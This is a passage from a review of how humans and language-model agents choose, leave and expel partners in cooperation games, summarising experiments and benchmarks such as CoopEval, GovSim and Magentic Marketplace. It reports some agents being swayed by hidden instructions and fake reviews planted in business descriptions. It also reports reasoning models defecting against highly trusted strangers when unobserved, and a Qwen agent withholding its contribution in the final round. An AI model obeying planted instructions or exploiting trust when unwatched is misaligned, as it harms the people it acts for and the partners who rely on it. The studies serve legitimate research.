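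An entry fee for each name deters cheats without mistreating newcomers, but it can exclude the poor. Suppose α is 0.1 and rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A rich player who cheats gains 1 and has a 90% chance of needing a new name, so the fee must be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, to deter cheating. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 from the whole game, so they would stay away.

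Friedman and Resnick prefer names that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies one name per person for each community, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from learning which name it has certified. Members can then stay anonymous but can't escape their record by changing names, and they can safely defect against anyone without a certificate. With AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or company that runs them. Otherwise, an operator could replace any agent that had a bad reputation with a new copy.

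### Choosing by label

People also choose partners by characteristics that are no guide to conduct. In Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, 2,234 people bargained online in groups of three. At least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and they could leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but each was labelled "Human" or "AI". Players saw the other two players' labels but not their own.

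In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round:

| | Labelled AI | Labelled Human |
|---|---|---|
| **Included in the final agreement** | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| **Average earnings when included** | £0.87 | £1.00 |
| **Average earnings over all rounds** | £0.73 | £0.88 |

About 71% of the AI partners' disadvantage came from worse terms and 29% from exclusion, so counting only how often people chose them would miss most of it. The disadvantage began with the opening offer. When players labelled Human faced one opponent labelled Human and one labelled AI, they first offered the Human 3.3 points and the AI 2.4. They reached 63% of their two-player agreements with the Human.

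The gap did not clearly narrow over ten rounds with the same partners, although the players could see how everyone behaved. It was also about the same whether the instructions presented the AI as independent (£0.16 a round) or as acting for a person (£0.15). Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain for them might therefore get a worse deal even if the agent bargains exactly as they would. But real AI agents may behave differently from people, which would give players a reason to take the label into account.

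A good record can reduce this kind of disadvantage without removing it. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants decided whether to give tokens to people or to bots. Their odds of giving were about four times as high when an observer who might later help them would learn of it. They gave to bots much less often than to people. The prospect of a reputation narrowed this difference, but people still received more.

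### Choosing by speed

AI agents have biases of their own. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, language-model agents shopped for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, while other agents represented the businesses. A shopping agent could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay for one. It was given its customer's requirements and told to find a business that met all of them at the lowest price.

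The agents usually accepted the first proposal they received, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. In many cases they almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most, but when hiring contractors it still accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. The order of businesses in the search results mattered much less. Most of the stronger models chose about equally among three identical businesses regardless of position, though the small Qwen3-4B picked the third one listed 57% to 67% of the time.

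Taking the first acceptable proposal does no harm when all the proposals are equally good, but when a better one arrives later, it rewards businesses more for answering quickly than for improving their offers. In the biological markets described earlier, competition raised quality because choosers compared candidates. An agent that stops at the first acceptable proposal doesn't make that comparison, even when it has several candidates.

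When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive first. When the researchers instead gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare proposals more carefully.

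Some agents also believed what businesses wrote about themselves. Bansal and colleagues added fake awards, invented customer reviews or hidden instructions to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent more money to businesses with these additions. The market had no ratings from earlier customers, so agents could not check a business's claim to have served 50,000 satisfied diners against any record.

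## Joining, leaving and being expelled from groups

In a pair, leaving gets rid of the partner who cheated. In a five-person team where one member does no work, anyone who leaves because of him also leaves three colleagues who do their share. Leaving also makes the team smaller, which can change how much the others gain by contributing. Unlike the members of a pair, the four who work can stay together and expel the fifth, even if he wants to stay.

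### When a group should break up

Under the Walk Away rule, an agent stays if things are good and otherwise leaves. *Principles of cooperation across systems* applies this rule to groups as well as to single partners. "Good" is harder to define in a group, because a group may contain four cooperators and one defector.

Qu, Kurokawa and Han (2021), in *Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion*, simulated 200 players in public goods games, played in groups of five with a multiplier of 3. Each player was either a contributor or a defector, and left its group if the number of defections in a round exceeded its fixed limit. If any player left, the whole group broke up and all five returned to a pool to form new groups at random.

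When cooperation was common, the most successful players were contributors who tolerated one defection. Each player starts a round with 1 unit and ends it with 3 if all five contribute. With one defector, each contributor still ends with 3 × 4/5 = 2.4, much more than the 1 they would have if nobody contributed. Tolerance also helps groups survive mistakes. If each of five contributors defects by accident 1% of the time, a group that tolerates no defections breaks up about once in 20 rounds, compared with about once in 1,000 for a group that tolerates one.

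Qu and colleagues gave players a random amount of extra tolerance that did not depend on how their group had behaved. Cooperation declined as this tolerance grew, because defectors could keep exploiting the same group. At the highest level, only about 10% of players cooperated. Cooperation rose when dissatisfied players instead looked back at the previous round and stayed if it had been satisfactory. Cooperative groups then survived an isolated mistake, but two bad rounds in a row still ended a group.

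Staying too long can also hurt cooperation because it keeps groups large. In *Cooperation in public goods games* (Wardil and Amaral, 2018), members drop out at random and never return, and the game ends after a fixed number of rounds or when fewer than two players remain. As in the voluntary public goods game, a player gains by contributing once the group is smaller than the multiplier.

In a game with ten players, a multiplier of 8 and at most ten rounds, cooperators do best when each player has about a 77% chance of staying for another round. A player gains by contributing only when the group has fewer than eight members, and at 77% the average group has 7.7 members by the second round and keeps shrinking. At 95%, the average group doesn't fall below eight until the sixth round. At 99%, it still has about nine members when the game ends, so players never gain by contributing. Cooperators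 also do worse when the chance of staying is very low, because the game ends almost as soon as the group is small enough. Without a limit on the number of rounds, cooperators would do best by staying.

However, players in this model cannot choose to leave. Wardil and Amaral point out that if they could, the cooperators would leave, since defectors would have no reason to.

Cooperators who leave may also find that defectors follow them. In a 1999 experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, people could move to another group or start a new one. Nosenzo and Tufano describe the effect on cooperation as positive, because people contributed more than zero, the amount theory predicts for self-interested players. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, stress instead that little cooperation lasted, because anyone could join any group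 and cooperators had no protection from free-riders. The two descriptions are compatible, since even low contributions are above zero. To protect itself, a cooperative group has to discipline newcomers or keep some of them out.

### Joining a group that can punish

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which people chose between a group that could punish its members and one that could not. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes it in detail. The 84 participants played in sets of twelve for 30 rounds and chose a group at the start of each round. Each group then played a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, and every member had 20 units to contribute or keep.

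Everyone then received another 20 units. In one group, members could spend these on each other, and each unit spent either gave someone 1 or took 3 away. In the other group, members kept them. Each player earned 52 a round if everyone cooperated fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. The multiplier was low enough that the dilemma remained even in smaller groups.

In the first round, only 37% of participants chose the punishing group over the group without punishment. They earned an average of 38.1 units, compared with 44.4 in the other group, because members punished free-riders heavily. But contributions in the group without punishment soon collapsed. From the fifth round onwards, high contributors in the punishing group earned more than free-riders in the other group. By the last round, 93% of participants chose the punishing group. Over the whole game, its members contributed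 an average of 18.3 units, compared with 2.9 in the other group.

The punishing group attracted uncooperative people as well as cooperative ones. Among participants who moved into it, 80% contributed more than they had the round before, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Among those who moved out, 71% contributed less. Most newcomers (63%) also began to punish immediately, although they would have earned more by leaving the punishment to others.

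*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all of the study's criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose the punishing group in the last round. In Oxford and Warsaw, members of the punishing group contributed more than those in the other group but did not earn significantly more.

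Gürerk also tested rewards and punishments separately. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both. In a group that could only reward, contributions started fairly high and then fell.

### The same choice for language models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models choose between the two groups. Seven agents played 15 rounds with the same payoffs as in the 2006 experiment. They could see what everyone had done but could not talk to one another or recognise individuals from one round to the next. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

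| Model | Chose the punishing group | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort (reasoning)** | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning)** | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low effort (reasoning)** | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
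| **o1-preview (reasoning)** | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| **o1-mini (reasoning)** | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. The explanations from o1-mini described contributing nothing as the best way to maximise its own payoff in a group without punishment. Those from Llama 3.3 more often cited the effects of its contributions on the group's earnings and other agents' behaviour.

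More reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. On average, o3-mini contributed more when it put more effort into reasoning, but the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the tests in early 2025, so all of these models are now old.

Choosing the punishing group did not guarantee high contributions. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose that group but contributed only about half its units. GPT-4o mini chose it much less often and contributed more.

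People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o never punished. A reward moves one unit from one agent to another, so it doesn't increase the group's total. Among people, contributions fell in groups that could only reward, but Llama 3.3 agents kept contributing even though they hardly ever punished. Fear of punishment therefore probably doesn't explain their high contributions, and they might have contributed as much in the other group.

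According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), costly punishment lowered contributions in four of nine language models. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most, and stayed the same in the two that never punished. This correlation alone does not show that punishing caused the decline, because agents may also punish more when others stop contributing. But comparing results with and without punishment suggests that at least some models respond to punishment differently from people.

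### Saying one would leave, and paying to leave

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, October 2026) compared what language-model agents said about leaving a group with what they did when they had to give something up to leave. The agents belonged to groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of another. Chen then continued each agent's history with five scripted rounds. In one version, another group excluded the agent's group, blamed it and took its points. In a second, two members of the agent's own group targeted the agent while the others went along. In a third, nothing unusual happened.

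The agents answered a questionnaire that asked whether they would switch groups. When there were three groups, Chen also offered them a chance to switch for 3 of their 10 points. The two measures often disagreed when another group was the aggressor:

| Model | Said it would leave | Paid to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o** | 23–30% | 100% |
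| **o3** | 0% | Between 30% and 72% |

Of the agents that left their group, 82% to 100% joined the neutral third group. With only two groups, leaving would have meant joining the aggressors, and almost no agent said it would do that. An agent may therefore stay only because it has no better group to join.

What agents said and what they did matched much more closely when members of their own group had targeted them. Between 58% and 100% of agents said they would leave, depending on the model, and in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models at least 92% paid to leave. When nothing unusual had happened, no agent paid to leave in 13 of the models, so the offer alone did not make agents leave.

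The difference may arise because the questionnaire and the offer measure different things. Chen finds that what agents say depends mainly on which individuals have treated them well. An agent that outsiders have robbed has no complaint about its own group, so it says it would stay. But if it expects to keep losing 1 point a round, giving up 3 points to leave is worthwhile if the robbery would last more than three rounds. When its own group is at fault, both how the agent has been treated and the losses it expects favour leaving.

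Chen's other results also suggest that agents express more loyalty when they give up nothing by doing so. When agents divided points that they could not keep, a group label alone typically led them to give about 6 points more to their own side. When they could keep points, the difference fell to about 2. However, Chen did not let the targeted agents leave without giving something up, so it is unclear how much that sacrifice matters.

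A standing invitation from the third group also made agents more likely to leave. With it, 24% to 80% left even though nobody had mistreated them, compared with 1% to 7% without it. In another experiment, Chen let agents change groups for free and keep their wealth. No agent did so in eight of the fifteen models, and at most 10% did in six others, even though some of the groups on offer were richer. When the richest other group invited them, all GPT-4o mini agents and 93% of GPT-4o agents moved, but at most 3% did in six other OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, and at most 2% in the three Claude models tested. Agents in most models therefore stayed even when leaving was free, so agents that flee an attack may not move for a better deal.

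### Voting members out

People contribute more when their group can expel them. Cinyabuguma and colleagues put students in groups of sixteen for fifteen rounds. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar contributed paid each member 20 cents, $3.20 in total. In some games, members could vote after each round to expel someone. If at least half agreed, that person spent the rest of the game in a second group, whose members received only $5 a round and could not vote. Each expulsion cost everyone who had voted for it 25 cents.

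Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67% of the students' money in the first round to 8% in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, they contributed 83% in the first round, before anyone could vote, and almost 98% by the twelfth. Each group expelled 4.5 people on average. Groups of other students, who played with expulsion twice, expelled an average of 2.25 people the first time and 1.25 the second. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) note in a working paper on the experiment that contributions dropped sharply in the last round, when no vote followed. The threat of expulsion therefore raised contributions, as did removing low contributors.

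Language-model agents find it harder to agree on an expulsion. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (September 2026) put five agents in charge of a shared fishery for up to twelve rounds, using an extended version of the GovSim benchmark. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if it falls short with no savings. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity, so the agents can safely take half the fish from a full lake. They can also write laws as short computer programs, which a majority must approve. A law can limit catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent.

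In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls until the agents can safely take only 28 units a round. This is enough for four agents but not five, so without savings the group has to remove someone or let someone starve. Across all versions of the game, 17% of proposed laws selected someone to remove when the agents tested them, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 such laws would have removed at least two agents, more than necessary if the lake was full. Agents that would be removed voted for these laws 6% of the time, and those that would stay did so 18% of the time.

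Rehm also tested votes outside the game by showing eight models the same removal law under different conditions. When the law named the voter, the models approved their own removal at these rates:

| State of the fishery | Safe catch by the end | Needed for five agents | Accepted own removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abundant** | 50 | 35 | 4% |
| **Under pressure** | 32.5 | 35 | 8% |
| **Unable to feed everyone** | 28 | 35 | 34% |

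Adding a single note could change these rates greatly. When the fishery could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a note about their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after a note telling them to act in their own interest. The 34% is therefore a poor measure of any stable willingness to sacrifice themselves. Averaged over all three conditions, the note about duty raised agents' acceptance of their own removal by about 36 percentage points, but their approval of removing another agent by only 6. The note about self-interest raised approval of removing another agent by 13 points.

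Procedural rules protected other agents better than warnings about harm did. Approval of removing another agent fell by 28 points when a note required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposed law provided. It fell by only 10 points when a note stated that the agent would not survive removal.

Timing also affected how agents voted on removals. In another test, they approved a removal 8% of the time when the law took effect immediately and the ballot named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Two-thirds of voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed what the law would do. When the ballot named the future victim, approval of the delayed removal fell to 33%, mainly because agents voted against their own removal.

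### Harm to those outside

One objection to expulsion is that it can make a group look more cooperative by moving the harm elsewhere. Cinyabuguma and colleagues partly answer this, because they found that average contributions were higher with expulsion even when they counted the people expelled. But average contributions do not show who gained. Suppose a group of sixteen expels four people and the remaining twelve contribute their full $10 each. Every member receives 20 cents for each dollar contributed, so each of the twelve earns $24 a round. The four expelled people have $5 each and do best to keep it, because a dollar contributed in a group of four returns only 80 cents in total. If nobody had contributed or been expelled, each of the sixteen would have earned $10. Expulsion therefore raises average earnings from $10 to about $19 but leaves the four expelled people with half of what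 they would have earned if nobody had cooperated.

Rehm's main measure of success can hide the same problem. A community counts as surviving if it lasts twelve rounds without anyone starving, and expelled agents don't count as losses. In the harshest version of the fishery, the survival rate rose from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 communities) when agents reasoned at greater length before acting, and by the same amount when the community instead started with 100 units in a shared treasury. All 11 survivors in the longer-reasoning group had expelled members, while 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five. Communities could therefore survive without expelling anyone, but this alternative required extra resources.

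Groups can also harm outsiders. In *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, simulated agents could treat others according to their group or their individual behaviour. When agents could not move, 75% judged others by group, and most of these cooperated with their own group and defected against outsiders. With even a little mobility, about 80% judged others individually, and most of those played tit-for-tat. Agents that move meet more outsiders, so they can rely less on favours from their own group. Freedom to move may therefore weaken the hostility that makes exclusion harmful, if other groups admit those who move.

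Chen's results suggest that an individual's record can also matter more than a group label. When a member of an agent's own group had been stingy towards it and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. But an agent that has just changed groups has no record with the new members. When agents divided ten points between an established member and a newcomer, those in 11 of the 15 models gave the newcomer only about one point.

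## What current benchmarks let agents choose

A cooperation test is a better guide to an open marketplace if its agents have the choices that a marketplace offers. It matters whether they can refuse to play, leave a partner or pick one. It also matters what they get when they do, what they lose by changing partners, and what they know about possible partners.

Seven well-known tests differ in what they let agents choose. *CoopEval* compares ways of supporting cooperation in four small games. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) has successive generations of agents give resources to one another. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents treat scripted opponents, strangers with a reputation score, and each other. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) has groups of six play a collective-risk game, in which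 they must raise enough money to avert a catastrophe. In GovSim, the 2024 benchmark that Rehm extended with laws and expulsions, five agents share a resource such as a fishing lake.

The other two tests have richer settings. Melting Pot, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, places reinforcement-learning agents in small game worlds with unfamiliar partners. The Concordia contest does much the same for language-model agents, in scenes written in ordinary language (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*).

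| Test | Refuse? | Leave? | Pick a partner? | Payoff instead | Switching cost | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoopEval** | No | No | No | None | None | Up to three past rounds, if the game is repeated |
| **Donor game** | No | No; each pair lasts one round | No | None | None | The recipient's last gift and up to two earlier gifts in the chain |
| **SODE** | No | No | No | None | None | The current match, or a stranger's score and short history |
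| **Collective-risk game** | No | No | No | None | None | Every past contribution in the group |
| **GovSim** | No | No | No | None | None | What the others have caught and said |
| **Concordia contest** | Partly: a merchant can turn down a price | Only if the program running the scene allows it | Partly: friends choose which pub to visit | Varies by scene | Varies by scene | Its own memories and what others say |
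| **Melting Pot arenas** | Partly: by keeping away | Yes, after each game | Yes, by approaching it | Nothing until the next game | Time spent moving around | What it has seen nearby |

### Where agents have some choice

Melting Pot offers the most freedom. In its arena version of the prisoner's dilemma, eight agents move around a map and collect tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting. Two agents play when one hits the other with a beam, and the tokens they carry determine their payoffs. An agent can approach one player and avoid another, but it can't decline to play once a beam hits it. This kind of choice also depends on other skills, so an agent that keeps meeting defectors may be bad at recognising them or just bad at getting around the map.

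The Concordia contest used five scenarios: a reality show with small games, a night out at the pub, haggling over fruit, a possible strike, and an alliance between two villages. Smith and colleagues list partner choice among the skills these scenarios test, but their descriptions of the scenarios include no separate action for choosing a partner. The nearest equivalents are choosing which pub to visit and not completing a sale. Agents act in free text, so an agent could try to leave any scene, but a program called the game master determines what happens next.

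Smith and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for relying on fixed partners and propose testing agents with unfamiliar ones. This shows whether an agent can adapt to new partners, but the organisers still decide whom it meets, so it doesn't show whom the agent would choose.

Several prominent benchmarks leave out partner choice, but other studies of AI agents include it. RepuNet's agents can cut ties, agents in some network experiments can change whom they are connected to, and language models have chosen between groups. Vallinder and Hughes mention a 2024 simulation of a virtual town in which customer agents chose among restaurants, and the competition improved what the restaurants offered. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, a host agent recruited a partner based on personality. Neutral hosts mostly picked conscientious partners, while conscientious hosts mostly preferred vigilant or open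 ones.

Like the first five tests in the table, other experiments don't let agents change partners. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) kept pairs and groups of three together for ten rounds.

### CoopEval's games and mechanisms

*CoopEval* allows the most direct comparison between ways of supporting cooperation. Its four games are all social dilemmas:

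| Game | What cooperating means | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Giving up 1 so that the other player gets 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | Asking for the highest price, $5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Trust game** | Investing, or sharing the returns | 10 | 4 |
| **Public goods game, three players** | Paying 1 into a pot that grows by half | 1.5 | 1 |

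In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Undercutting a $5 rival by a dollar earns $6 instead of $5. The same reasoning applies at $4 and $3, until both sellers ask for $2.

In the trust game, an investor has already given a partner $1 and decides whether to add another $4. The money quadruples, and the partner either shares it equally or keeps it all. If the investor adds the $4 and the partner keeps everything, the investor gets nothing and the partner gets $20.

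The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was instructed to maximise its own points. When they played the unmodified games once, five of the six defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results describe models from around the end of 2025.

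The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players meet again. With reputation, players meet new partners who can see some of their history. With mediation, players can let a program move for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program might cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does. A player whose partner delegates then gets a payoff of 1 by defecting, but 2 by delegating too.

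With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then keeps only 1 of 3 points and the cooperator ends up with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

*CoopEval* includes a proof that each mechanism can support full cooperation among self-interested players, at least if further rounds are likely enough or players can see enough of the past. In practice, the models used some mechanisms much better than others. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

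| Mechanism | Average score | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, including partners' past partners** | 0.23 | Not available |
| **Reputation, own history only** | 0.32 | Not available |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The first column gives every model equal weight. The second comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. This selection nearly eliminated cooperation when there was no mechanism, and made it almost universal under the three mechanisms that could be tested this way.

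Tewolde, who led the work on *CoopEval*, warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that this ranking applies to particular versions of the mechanisms. Agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use, but had no way to agree on what counts as a good reputation. Tewolde also suggests that contracts may do well because they change the payoffs openly and so are easy to understand, whereas an agent has to work out what a partner's history means.

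Agents can reject a contract or decline to delegate to a mediator, but they still have to play the same game with the same partner. Because their payoff depends on the other player either way, this is not the kind of refusal that an optional game allows.

### A good record, but no better partner

Cooperation falls when partners keep changing. The average score is 0.59 with a fixed partner. It is 45% lower when agents meet new partners and see only those partners' recent history, and 61% lower when they also see how those partners' earlier partners behaved.

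In both versions of reputation, the program draws each new partner at random. A good record can lead that partner to cooperate, but it can't improve an agent's chances of meeting a cooperator. Suppose half the agents always defect and the other half cooperate only with each other, and everyone knows which are which. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gets 2 from another cooperator and 1 from a defector, or 1.5 on average. A defector always gets 1. If cooperators could choose one another, they would get 2 every round, doubling the advantage of a good record from 0.5 to 1.

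Random pairing also makes a good record harder to keep. In the same example, a cooperator has to defect whenever it meets a defector. A record covers three rounds, so the chance that it contains at least one defection is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. The simpler version of reputation doesn't show how the defector had behaved earlier, so the cooperator's next partner can't tell whether the cooperator's defection was justified. The fuller version includes this information, but the models did worse with it. If agents could choose their partners, a cooperator could avoid defectors and keep a clean record.

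The models reacted to bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Since partners lack a history only in the first round, this difference may just reflect a decline in cooperation after that round. It is therefore unclear whether the models treated partners with a good record better than those with no record.

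*CoopEval* cites mathematical work on games in which a player can either stay with a partner or look for another, a design between repetition and reputation, but does not test this option. Tewolde writes that a mechanism could change whom an agent meets, though the example he gives of a mechanism to add next would tell agents how similar they are to their partners.

### What might change if agents could choose

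Some of these results don't depend on who chooses the partners. If two strangers agree to play a prisoner's dilemma once, each still gains by defecting, and choosing among strangers without information is guesswork. There is no obvious reason why recent models would stop defecting. But their low earnings might not persist if they could refuse to play. If refusing gave each agent 1.5 points, a population in which everyone refused would score 0.5 on *CoopEval*'s scale without anyone cooperating.

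Contracts should also keep their advantage, provided that agents can't escape payment by leaving. In the example above, the contract makes cooperation the better move even against a partner that plans to leave. If an agent could defect and leave without paying, it would again get 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating. The terms of contracts might also change, because an agent that did badly out of one deal could look for a partner offering better terms. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56.

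The near-perfect score for repetition after selection would be much harder to maintain if agents could leave at any time, without penalty, for a stranger who knew nothing about them. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 point more than in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so *CoopEval*'s scores match earnings in the donation game. With the main experiment's 0.8 chance of another round, the limit that Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara derived would cap average earnings in equilibrium at 0.75. The reported 0.99 is an average over four games, none of which can average more than 1, so the score in the prisoner's dilemma must have been at least about 0.97. Self-interested agents could not sustain that under these conditions, but language models might if they didn't use the chance to cheat and leave.

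*CoopEval* varied the probability of another round in the prisoner's dilemma and found little effect on cooperation under repetition. It tested only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all well above the 0.5 that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation in this game. An agent that fully accounted for future rounds could behave the same way at all three, so the result doesn't show that these models ignore the future or that the threat of being left would fail to deter them.

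### Assigned recipients in the donor game

In the donor game, 12 agents start with 10 units each. In every round the program pairs them at random, never repeating a pair, and one member of each pair decides how much to give. The other receives double that amount. A donor can give nothing, but that counts as defecting and goes on its record, so it can't decline neutrally. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and then write their own. This continues for ten generations.

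Vallinder and Hughes found that average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In the first generation, agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a certain level of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection.

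Such a threshold might disappear if donors could choose their recipients. A few generous agents could then give to one another, whereas now the program often makes them give to or depend on less generous agents. Choice might also reduce the need for detailed records, as it did in Roberts's simulation of indirect reciprocity. In this experiment, when donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation rose less with Claude and did not rise with Gemini.

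The differences between models may be more durable. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. These shifts could raise or lower cooperation regardless of how agents are paired, and Vallinder and Hughes could not separate them from the effect of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a different experiment that includes a version without selection to separate the two effects.

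### Giving in when there is no way out

Jung and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, three of them reasoning models, against opponents that followed fixed rules for 30 rounds. Some opponents were generous, and others were extortionate, cooperating just often enough to make giving in worthwhile while taking the larger share for themselves. The reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. The other two models cooperated almost equally with both, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance.

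That label depends partly on the lack of an exit. In theory, a player who can't leave earns the most by always cooperating with either kind of opponent, even though an extortionate opponent earns more than the player does. A model that treats the two alike could therefore be responding profitably as well as failing to notice exploitation. If the model could leave and was likely to find a generous partner, staying with an extortionate one would be harder to defend.

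Another result suggests that partner selection could also put cooperators at risk. Jung and colleagues showed models a stranger's score, which ranged from −5 to 5. When nobody would learn of their move, reasoning models sometimes defected more often against a stranger with a perfect score than against one with a score of 4. The difference was small, but agents like these might pick the most trustworthy candidate to exploit it, as Anastassacos and colleagues' agents did early in training.

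In the Concordia contest, the average agent scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuading others and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. That weakness would matter less if agents could leave a partner who behaved badly and find a better one, but it would still matter in a strike, because workers can't easily replace all their colleagues. Every agent in the contest ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, so newer models may do much better at these tasks.

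### A shortfall in the last round

In Huynh and colleagues' game, six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, an agent pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. The group can reach 120 with equal contributions of 20 units per agent, or 2 per round.

Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four models also contributed at zero risk, where contributing could only lose them money. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, still gave 18 units after the researchers removed phrases that might suggest a duty to contribute, but gave 0.3 once they told it that only its own final payoff mattered. Partner choice would not make contributing worthwhile when there is no loss to prevent, so this result should hold unless agents use contributions to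 attract partners.

Group success depends heavily on who is in the group. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. The Qwen agent typically contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Letting the others leave or expel it during the game would probably not help, because it behaves like them until the last round. They would need to see its record from earlier games and be able to choose whom to play with.

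Population size also affected which model did best in the long run. When Huynh and colleagues simulated agents copying those who earned more, a population of six favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its partners. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. Huynh and colleagues also summarise a 2026 study, co-written by Vallinder and Hughes, in which prompts became selfish when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups. Neither study let agents choose their groups, but both suggest that a model's success depends on how agents are grouped as well as on how it behaves.

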